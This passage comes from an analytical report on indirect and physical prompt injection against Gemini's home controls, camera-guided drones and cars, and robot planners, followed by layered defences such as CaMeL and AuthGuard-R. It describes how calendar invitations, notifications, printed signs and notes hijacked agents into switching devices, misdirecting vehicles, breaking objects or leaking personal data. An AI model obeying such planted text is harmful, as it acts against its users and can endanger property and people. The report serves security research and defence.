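3. The victim gave an ordinary reply, such as thanking the assistant. The orchestrator then followed the planted instructions and called the Google Home agent, which turned on the boiler.

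Google had built some separation into this design. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its own context private, so the calendar agent could not command the boiler. But the calendar agent had to send its output to the orchestrator so that the user could hear about the meetings, and that output included the attacker's text. The control units that linked the Impala's separate buses had created a similar weakness.

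The attack was also hard for users to trace, because someone who thanks an assistant and then hears the boiler start has little reason to suspect a calendar entry.

### Fourteen scenarios

The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes. In short-term context poisoning, planted text changes what the assistant tells the user during one session. Long-term memory poisoning changes what the assistant stores about the user, so the effect outlasts the session. In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the text also carries out the attack, for example when the calendar agent deletes a meeting. Automatic agent invocation brings in a second agent, as in the boiler attack. Automatic app invocation opens programs outside the assistant, such as Zoom or a web browser, and worked only on Android phones.

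The last column below gives the researchers' estimate of the risk if an assistant had a set of defences that they proposed.

| Class | Scenario | Risk | With proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
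| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| | Turning on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file to the phone | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
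| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high or critical. The table has ten such scenarios out of 14, which is 71%. The 73% probably comes from counting the video scenario twice, because it takes up two rows in the paper's own table.

The evidence is also stronger for some scenarios than for others. The disinformation case relies on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The worm was extrapolated from the email theft, and the phishing case was extrapolated from a test in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project. The three home scenarios are among the better supported because the researchers filmed the devices responding.

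### How the boiler was rated high, then low

In the researchers' version of TARA, the car industry's rating procedure, an attack's impact is its worst score in four categories. For the boiler, they rated the effect on safety as moderate, the cost and disruption as minor, and the loss of privacy as negligible, so the overall impact was moderate.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack, the reverse of the car scale.

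| Factor | As tested | With proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (laptop or phone) | 1 (cluster of AI processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level AI skills) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
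| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Risk, with moderate impact | High | Low |

The fall from high to low risk is less certain than it looks, because the researchers did not attack Gemini again after Google repaired it. They assumed an assistant with five defences they chose, such as comparing what it would do with and without the outside text, and estimated what an attacker would need to get past them. The average of 1.17 is also just below 1.2, where "moderately likely" begins. If the attacker needed weeks to prepare instead of months, the average would be 1.33, which would make the boiler a medium risk and the windows a high one.

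The windows scenario is as likely as the boiler scenario but has a higher impact. The researchers rated a possible burglary as severe, but they rated the whole scenario critical because of privacy, since someone could photograph the occupant through an open window. That reasoning seems weak, because people can also see through closed windows. Based on the burglary alone, the risk would have been very high, one step below critical.

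The boiler's rating, by contrast, may be too low. The physical effect of switching it on is rated negligible, which is reasonable if the boiler has a working thermostat. But many smart-home devices are plugs and relays that switch whatever the owner has connected to them. Gemini could use the same kind of tool call to turn on a lamp, or an electric heater with laundry drying on it.

Like the car scale, the researchers' scale has no factor for how often an attack succeeds.

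### Google's countermeasures

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. On 13 June it described five layers of protection in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025):

- Classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise malicious instructions, filter them out of emails and files before Gemini answers.
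- Reminders placed around the outside text tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Software removes suspicious links and refuses to load images from outside addresses.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions.
- When a defence stops an attack, the user gets a notice.

The researchers said these protections were missing or ineffective when they ran their tests. In a statement printed in their paper, Google said it had since extended the confirmations to cover device control and actions that cross from one application to another. The statement called the attacks "theoretical", although Google had received video of them.

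The confirmation matters most for the boiler. The classifiers and reminders make Gemini less likely to follow a stranger's text, but some will get through. A confirmation can still stop the action if the user understands the question.

Google checked its fixes by rerunning the researchers' prompts along with many variations. That was a sensible way to test whether the known attacks still worked, but an attacker who has seen the defences will try different attacks.

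### A second attack, through phone notifications

On 17 August 2025, less than two weeks after the Black Hat talk, SafeBreach reported that Yair, one of the same researchers, had again made Gemini operate windows, boilers and lights. This time the hostile text arrived in a notification from an ordinary messaging app, and Gemini read it when the user asked to hear new messages. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack worked only on Android, where the assistant can read notifications from other apps. Google confirmed on 14 November that better classifiers had stopped it, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. There is no evidence that anyone used the method maliciously.

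Yair found that Google's new check refused planted instructions that were unrelated to the conversation. He got past it by having the user say yes without realising what the question was. The check could establish that the user had agreed to something, but the hijacked assistant asked the question and could mislead the user about what they were approving. A confirmation is much stronger when separate software writes it from the actual tool call.

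The second attack also changed Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar invitations had not managed to do. In the demonstration, Gemini stored a false name for the user. The memory belongs to the account, so the false entry followed the user to every device where they used Gemini. A false name is harmless, but a false entry about when the house is usually empty, or who may enter it, would not be.

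This result casts doubt on the lower ratings. Suppose the notification attack took an expert most of a year to prepare, but needed only an ordinary phone and a way to message the victim. On the researchers' scale, the average would be:

(3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.83

That counts as likely, so the boiler is again a high risk and the windows a very high one. These scores are illustrative. The attack defeated Google's defences, not the five that the researchers had proposed. One of those five was stricter than a confirmation, since it would stop the assistant from starting any other agent once it had read outside material. It would also block honest requests, such as asking Gemini to check the first meeting of the day and set the heating to match.

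Google fixed the problem by changing its own servers, so owners didn't have to install an update or plug in a USB stick. The confirmed fix still came almost three months after the report. During that time, users could have protected themselves by turning off Gemini's access to notifications, but few would have known to do so because SafeBreach had not yet published the attack.

### What risk remains

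The researchers concluded that good defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but they expected more sophisticated attacks. They warned in particular about assistants that process incoming messages automatically, because an attack could then work without the victim asking the assistant anything. They also foresaw attacks with no chosen victim, in which someone plants text in a public place, such as a restaurant's listing on an online map, and waits for any assistant to read it. They advised users to review what their assistants are allowed to do and whether each function is worth the risk.

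In January 2026, the security company Miggo described a different calendar attack on Gemini, which could bypass privacy settings and expose details of a user's meetings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). Google had already dealt with it, and it did not involve household devices. But it shows that a calendar invitation could still carry hostile text into Gemini after Google's first round of repairs.

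Google's AI security team now describes indirect prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Google catalogues each new attack, generates variants of it, and uses them to retrain its classifiers and harden Gemini. In urgent cases, it can change fixed rules about links and tool calls without retraining a model. It also simulates attacks with a defence switched on and off to measure its effect. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rate, so outsiders can't judge how many attempts an attacker would need.

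### How far the demonstration goes

The attack works only if the victim asks Gemini about their meetings and then replies to it. The researchers call this a "half-click" attack because people check their calendars several times a day anyway. That reasoning is fair for people who check through Gemini, but someone who opens the calendar directly would never trigger the attack.

The invitation also has to reach the calendar. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email, and the two stricter settings would keep most strangers out. The researchers argue that most people probably never change the default, and that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. That is plausible, since a person with a grudge has more reason than a distant stranger to open a victim's window, heat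 their water or track their movements.

Physical harm was modest in every case. The researchers estimated that the attacks on the boiler or the lights would cost the owner under $100, even if the owner was away and took days to notice. They reserved their highest safety rating for attacks that threaten life, such as hijacking a car while someone is driving it. The harm was limited by the devices involved, not by the assistant's safeguards. Google Home can also control locks, so the same weakness would do more damage in a home with a connected front door.

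### From the house to the car

SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes the second attack as especially worrying for people who use Gemini hands-free, for instance while driving. A driver can't safely read the screen to check what the assistant is asking, so a spoken yes may be the only practical confirmation, and Yair bypassed that kind of confirmation. The assistant could also read out a false message in the name of someone the driver trusts, which requires no connected device.

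That test used a phone, and there seems to be no published case of anyone hijacking a car's built-in assistant this way, although Gemini in GM's cars already has access to strangers' text messages and control of the climate system. Polestar began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for American owners on 30 April 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Polestar starts rolling out Gemini in models with Google built-in* (2026). Both launches came after Google's November 2025 fix, which may also protect these cars if their assistants use the same classifiers. A carmaker would have to test the finished car to find out.

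## Written words in a robot's surroundings taken as commands

The attacks on Gemini came through a calendar or a phone notification. A robot with a camera can also read text on a wall, a parcel or a piece of cardboard that somebody holds up, and the language model that plans its actions may obey that text as if it were an order.

Earlier researchers attacked such robots by giving them orders directly. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak from 2024, subverted all three robot systems its creators tested.

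### Signs in front of drones and a small car

*CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether misleading signs could redirect the models that steer cars and drones. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, presented the work at an IEEE security conference in 2026. They assumed an attacker who can put a sign in the camera's view but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knows the vehicle's task and the model's standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand.

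The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two rooftops, and the sign was on the one crowded with people. In the second, a model in a research driving system called DriveLM answered a series of questions about six camera views and then chose an action, such as braking for pedestrians. In the third, a drone used a system called CloudTrack to look for a police car, and the misleading text was on a civilian car.

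They ran each task with two models that accept both images and text. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other was InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller, openly available model that can run on a vehicle's own computer. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. These are the results on images that the researchers had not used in designing the signs:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
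|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The columns without a sign matter because a model can make the same mistake without one. InternVL chose the attacker's driving action a third of the time with no sign in view, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, so the sign caused nearly all of its failures.

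In these tests, software added the signs to photographs or simulator images, and no vehicle moved. The team also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight, with one clear rooftop and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed in the debris in 92% of runs when there was a sign.

For the hardware test, they drove a small robotic car along a university hallway and blocked its path with a second vehicle. They printed signs and fixed them either to that vehicle or beside it:

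| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the blocking vehicle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside it | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The percentages measure how often the model directed the car to drive on. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then recommended moving forward because of the sign.

### What lowered the success rate

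A sign usually failed to mislead the robot unless both its words and its design were well chosen. On the landing task with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 26% when the sign had suitable words but a plain design, and to 6% when it had a good design but poorly chosen words. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the team doesn't fully understand why appearance matters so much.

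Signs designed for a single camera view worked on 84% of the landing images they were made for, but on only 48% of new ones. The lower figure is more realistic for that kind of sign, because an attacker rarely knows exactly where a drone will be when it takes a picture. Signs designed for several views worked almost as well on new images against GPT-4o, but against InternVL their success rate on the tracking task fell from 92.5% to 66.5%. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o being better at reading. If they are right, a model can become easier to mislead with signs as it gets better at reading.

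Adding artificial rain to the images did not reliably protect the models. The rate at which GPT-4o was misled fell from 91% to 80% on the tracking task but stayed about the same for landing, and InternVL became easier to mislead on both tasks. In the one example the researchers give with a genuine stop sign in the scene, GPT-4o still followed the false sign.

The attack is harder to develop than to repeat. Someone has to prepare a sign that works on a particular model, but the same sign can then work on any vehicle that uses that model for the same task. A risk rating based on the first attacker's effort would therefore soon be out of date, as with the published attacks on car components.

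### From a wrong answer to a crash

The hallway figures appear to be shares of photographs taken by the car's camera, and the share of drives that ended in a collision could be very different. UC Santa Cruz says the printed signs did override the car's navigation, but Burbano and colleagues give no count of crashes.

Suppose the car photographs the obstacle five times as it approaches, asks the model what to do each time, and gets independent answers. If a single "stop" is enough to halt the car, a sign that works on 42% of photographs gets it to the obstacle only about 1% of the time (0.42⁵), while a sign that works on 92.5% gets it there 68% of the time. But if the car commits to driving on at the first wrong answer, even the weaker sign succeeds about 93% of the time (1 − 0.58⁵). Successive photographs look alike, so real answers would tend to agree and the results would be less extreme.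 Still, the ordinary software that turns answers into movement may affect the danger as much as the model does.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-August 2026, makes a related criticism of jailbreak studies. A robot can agree to a harmful request and still fail to carry it out because the target is out of reach, the robot lacks the skill, or a collision limit stops it. Researchers who treat a failure to refuse as a physical attack therefore overstate the risk.

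### Notes on a robot arm's table

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) measured in detail whether a model accepted a written command, but not whether the robot carried it out. The researchers set up a table with a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, and three coloured baskets. They placed a printed note on the table, photographed the scene from above and asked a model to plan the next move. The correct plan was always to put a fruit in the blue basket.

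The experiment used 20 different hostile notes and one harmless control, each with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the user's order. Ten repetitions on each of three models made 5,670 trials. The harmless note never produced the kind of wrong plan the attackers wanted. The hostile notes did so in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

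The researchers then searched the models' written explanations for references to the note. Nearly every successful attack (99.9%) came with such a reference, so the overall success rate is roughly the product of two others:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it, if mentioned | Obeyed it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
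| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini look about equally safe in the last column, but for different reasons. Gemini noticed the note more often and rejected it more often. GPT-4o usually planned as if the note weren't there, and when it did mention the note, it obeyed three times out of four. GPT-4o's safety is therefore fragile, because a new version that pays more attention to its surroundings could be much easier to hijack. However, the method relies on a keyword search, which can't show whether a model overlooked a note or read it and left it out of a brief explanation.

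Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked on any model. Notes that claimed to come from someone in authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the user's command, and on Qwen in 6% to 13%. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models classify the source of a text largely by how it sounds.

More detailed orders from the user didn't help. Gemini followed the notes 21% of the time when the order only named the basket, and 41% of the time when it spelled out the whole sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives a hostile note something to overwrite.

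There is no rate of completed acts because the arm never moved. The models received still photographs and returned written plans, which nobody passed to the arm. The mistakes were also harmless, since the worst would have put a banana in the wrong basket. The researchers mention a more worrying possibility, that a note could make an arm extend fully towards a person, but they didn't test it. A model that will misplace fruit might refuse that order. If it didn't, limits on the arm's speed and force could still prevent an injury.

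### One robot reads, another acts

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi report both rates in *When Prompts Control Robots* (August 2026). They used a simulated kitchen in which a planner called LLaMAR, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, directed up to three robots in chores such as putting food in the fridge. They added hostile text either to the user's request or to a robot's list of observations, as if the robot had read the text on a notice on the counter. In most tests the text told the robot to break a mug and an egg.

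For a single robot with text in its surroundings, the planner attempted 50% of these unwanted actions and the simulated robot completed 46%, averaged over five kinds of message. With text in the user's request, both figures were 44%. The gap between attempted and completed actions averaged two percentage points across both routes. It came from a single run, in which the simulator rejected an action because the robot didn't meet a physical condition for it, such as holding the object. Nothing else between the planner and the simulated motors stopped a hostile action.

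The gap would probably be wider in a real kitchen, where a robot has to grip the mug and can drop or miss it. Figure's humanoids often failed at household chores in their home trials, and there is no reason to expect them to do better at chores set by a stranger than at those set by their owner. The simulator also models physics loosely, so a robot could still slice an egg after breaking it. A robot's clumsiness does offer protection, but its maker is working hard to make it less clumsy.

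Attacks involving longer tasks succeeded less often. When text in the surroundings asked for four dependent steps, ending with a knife inside a closed microwave, the average completion rate was 15%, compared with 63% for breaking the two objects with the same kinds of message. The planner struggled to complete long sequences that came from a notice, and it also struggled with its assigned work. Without any attack, a single robot fully completed the three test chores in 70%, 40% and 20% of runs. A better planner might resist hostile text more often, but it could also carry out more of the instructions it accepts.

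Counting completed actions misses some of the harm. Messages that gave false information about an appliance led to only 10% of the actions the attacker intended, but the robot put away no food in any of the ten runs. In another 10 of 80 runs, robots finished both their own job and the attacker's, so an owner who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong.

The text could also affect robots that hadn't seen it, because LLaMAR puts every robot's observations into one prompt and has the model choose all their next actions together. When the hostile notice was in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out unwanted actions in all five runs, but the first robot never did when the notice was in the second robot's observations. The researchers attribute this difference to the order of the prompt, since the model chooses the first robot's action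 before it processes the second robot's observations. With three robots, a notice seen by the first affected each of the others in three of five runs.

The second robot took an average of 2.0 unwanted actions per run, compared with 0.6 for the robot whose observations contained the notice. An investigator who examined only the robot that broke the mug would find no hostile text in its observations. Giving each robot a separate call to the model stopped the hijack from spreading in the basic test, but it did not prevent the original hijack.

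These team results come from very few runs. When the researchers repeated the two-robot test, the second robot misbehaved in 60% of runs instead of 100%. That is a difference of two runs out of five, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### Why there is no open service to close

Closing the Jeep's open service took nothing away from drivers, but preventing a robot from reading signs would remove a useful ability. A robot should be able to learn from a notice that a lift is out of order, and the same ability lets it read a false notice telling it to go somewhere else. The camera is working correctly in both cases. Liu and colleagues locate the fault in the authority that the model gives to the text.

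Makers put these models in vehicles partly because the models can read. A driving system has to obey stop signs, and Burbano and colleagues point to videos of autonomous cars struggling with workers who direct traffic around roadworks. Removing all text from the images would remove the signs along with the attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every hostile note by blanking out text, but they warn that a robot may then be unable to read a medicine label.

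Checking who put up a sign is harder than checking who sent a software update. In the conference presentation of *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues note that not all signs are static, so a car can't rely on comparing the signs it sees with a map of approved signs. A household robot might accept orders only from residents, but a car on a public street may get legitimate instructions from strangers, such as a police officer or a passer-by warning of a gas leak.

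*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two opposite errors by a real robot arm with a GPT-4o planner. In one test, the planner ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was still wet and planned to move the toy. In another, it refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words in a nearby artwork. Training the model to give less weight to text might prevent the second error but make the first more common. These are only two cases, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

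A repair is also harder to verify, because a test of a retrained model covers only the signs used in the test. With the Jeep, an engineer could confirm that the service no longer accepted connections, and the result would hold for every car with the same software.

### Real cameras and real machines

Few of these tests included every step from a physical sign to a physical movement:

| Test | How the text reached the model | What moved |
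|---|---|---|
| *CHAI*, still images | Software added it to the image | Nothing |
| *CHAI*, landing flight | Simulated camera | Simulated drone |
| *CHAI*, hallway | Printed sign and real camera | Small car, crashes not counted |
| Sorting fruit | Printed note and real camera | Nothing |
| Kitchen robots | Researchers inserted it as text | Simulated robots |
| Toy and artwork | Real text and real camera | Real arm, which refused the task because of the artwork |
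| Humanoid's walk | Researchers inserted it as text | Real humanoid |

In the last test, from *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), a humanoid robot left its planned loop partway and walked towards a computer. Its planner had no access to the camera, so the researchers typed in a description of the room and altered it. The experiment therefore shows that a false description can cause a planner to misdirect a large machine, but not that a sign can produce the false description. The best evidence for the whole chain, from sign to movement, is the hallway car test, which used a small vehicle in a building that the researchers controlled.

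The models were also old by the end of 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL in 2025. Newer models may well ignore more notices, and Qwen's 5% shows that the weakness varies a great deal even among models tested in the same way. But *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested 12 models for wearable devices, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash, found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make them more resistant to instructions in images. Attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give practical guidance, which a robot's planner does constantly. To learn how the best current models behave, someone would have to repeat the hallway test with them and let the attackers adapt.

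### Prototypes, products and incidents

DriveLM and LLaMAR are research systems, and cars on sale work differently. Ismail (2026) asked the industry about CHAI in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink*. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no model of this kind had yet controlled a production car by itself. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, said such an attack would matter only if a car relied on one model for everything from sensing to control. Its system combines several models with fixed safety rules, compares the camera with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and gives less weight to a new sign that other cars have not followed.

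Mobileye has an obvious interest in that answer, and it didn't offer an independent test. The argument is convincing for the most dangerous cases, because writing on cardboard can't stop a radar from detecting a pedestrian. It is weaker when a sign sends a car down the wrong street and the street is empty, because the radar has no obstacle to detect. A car that distrusts new signs might also ignore genuine ones at fresh roadworks. Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, called the research "a wake-up call, not a crisis", which seems about right for cars.

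Robots for homes and warehouses may become exposed sooner than cars. Alvaro Cardenas, who led the CHAI work with Cihang Xie, expects robots designed to interact naturally with people to rely on models that read images and text. These robots have fewer traffic rules and maps to check a sign against than cars do, though most also move more slowly.

None of these studies documents anyone using a sign to hijack a robot or vehicle outside research, and Ismail's sources treated this as a future danger. The survey by Liu and colleagues doesn't show whether it has happened, because its 58 records of attacks come from research, and they warn against using such counts to measure how often attacks happen. An incident could also go unnoticed, because someone could remove the sign before anyone inspects the scene. The only remaining evidence may then be the images the model received just before it acted,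 if the maker has kept them.

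## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A false sign does no harm until a model follows it and a machine carries out the result, so a designer has several chances to stop the attack. Training and filters can make the model less likely to follow the sign. The software can be designed to keep untrusted text away from the planner. An action gate can check each proposed action, and separate hardware can limit the machine's speed, force and area of movement. None of these works every time, which is the main reason to use more than one.

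### Training models to ignore a stranger's text

A developer can train a model on examples of injected text so that it learns to give such text less authority. Other defences change what the model reads. A filter can delete suspicious passages, or software can mark outside text to show where it came from and repeat the user's task after it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) observes that these defences generally depend on what a model has learned and so give no hard guarantee.

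AI models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that no attack succeeded against its model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also gives results for four Claude models after 15 attempts on a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan. The older figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and are for an agent that works by looking at a computer screen.

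| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Screen agent | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen agent | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | Screen agent | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 did slightly better on the Gray Swan test. The route of the attack matters too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A stranger would reach a car or home assistant through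 those same routes.

No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in twenty. A carmaker also can't assume that a browser result applies to a car. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but the screen agent built on the same model usually failed to resist attacks.

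The Opus 4.6 figures also show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give the attacker a 78.6% chance of getting in after about eight attempts. Reaching that chance took 200 attempts, presumably because many failed for the same reason. Assuming independence therefore exaggerates the danger here, but the attacker still got in more often than not, even with the extra safeguards.

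People who can adapt their attacks find weaknesses in every model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers also found 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. These differences between models protect the world as a whole more than they protect a single carmaker, whose cars may all run the same model.

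A 2% failure rate would be good for a spam filter but unacceptable for a front-door lock. Better training helps every other defence by reducing the number of attacks that reach it, but a maker shouldn't connect a model to a lock if training is the only defence.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), published in 2025, is meant to work even if a model obeys everything it reads. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, which is to divide the agent between a model that plans and a model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example in which an assistant has to tell Bob about a meeting at 3 pm and find his email address in a chat channel:

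1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a small program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message. It never sees what is in the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them as a variable.
3. The reading model looks through the messages and returns an address. It has no tools of its own, so a hostile message can make it return the wrong address but can't make it do anything else.
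4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short function that examines the tool call and its labels and then allows or refuses it.

Someone who can post in the channel therefore can't add a step to the program, such as deleting Bob's files. They can still try to replace Bob's address with their own, and the policy is meant to stop that.

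Suppose a user asks a home assistant to heat the house before the first meeting of the day. The planning model might write a program that reads the meeting's start time and turns on the heating an hour earlier. A hostile calendar invitation couldn't open the windows, because no step in the program opens them. At worst, the heating would come on at the wrong time. The researchers who attacked Gemini through its calendar proposed a stricter rule that would block even this legitimate request.

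### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that plans before it reads outside data completes fewer tasks. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filter-based defences because the programs it writes are usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

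CaMeL hinders newer models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had to add a description of what each tool returns, because the planning model must write code to process results it never receives.

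Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes the agent learns that it needs another step only when it sees the result of the last one, and by then it can no longer add steps. Some requests don't suit this design at all. If an owner asks a kitchen robot to cook the recipe on a web page, the steps are in the untrusted text, so the robot has to follow a stranger's instructions.

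Robots have a further difficulty, because they need to look around constantly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes one long program in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. A separate model looks at the screen and supplies the information the program needs to choose a branch, and the interpreter follows that branch. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's original kind of task. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

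An attacker can still deceive the model that interprets what the agent sees, for example with a fake button. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the deception selects a branch that the planner has already written. If a delivery robot is programmed to take the ramp when the lift is out of order, a false notice could send it to the ramp but not to another building. This is much safer than a robot that follows any sign, provided that the planner hasn't written a dangerous branch.

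### When several agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, one agent read job applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent a summary to a colleague. Someone had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner trusted the whole request, so the agent also emailed the details to an outsider.

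In boundary laundering, text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to another. Gemini's calendar and home agents had much the same weakness in 2025.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a separate set of data. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that includes a tool's output. The researchers tested each of five models on 949 attacks:

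| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

On the equipment tasks, multi-CaMeL cost another 3.2 percentage points on average, and less than one point for the two strongest models.

The 0.0% does not prove immunity, because GPT-5.5 also scored 0.0% with no protection at all. The researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks, which did not adapt to the defence. They also ran the test without security policies, so an attacker could still have corrupted data within a permitted step. The interpreter can also label some untrusted data as trusted, for example when a program sets a value to "yes" or "no" depending on a stranger's message.

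Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software, CaMeLoT, works out the different orders in which the program's steps could run and searches for one that breaks a rule. For a home robot, a rule might forbid unlocking the door before someone has approved the visitor. The original CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the robot was about to unlock the door, whereas CaMeLoT detects it in advance and has the planner try again. CaMeLoT handles loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs.

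### A safe trip to the wrong room

Many robot defences check whether an action is physically safe. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, point out that a safe action can still serve a mission nobody authorised. In their example, someone tells a robot to carry a package from Desk A to Room 101, but a malicious sign gives Room 103 as the new destination. The robot can drive there slowly without hitting anything, so a safety check would not stop it. Eslami and Yu's proposed checker for cars would also fail to stop a smooth drive to the wrong address.

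AuthGuard-R adds a second check, outside the model, of whether the operator approved the action:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a structured record of the mission. This names the robot, the package, the permitted rooms and actions, any limits on speed or force, and an expiry time.
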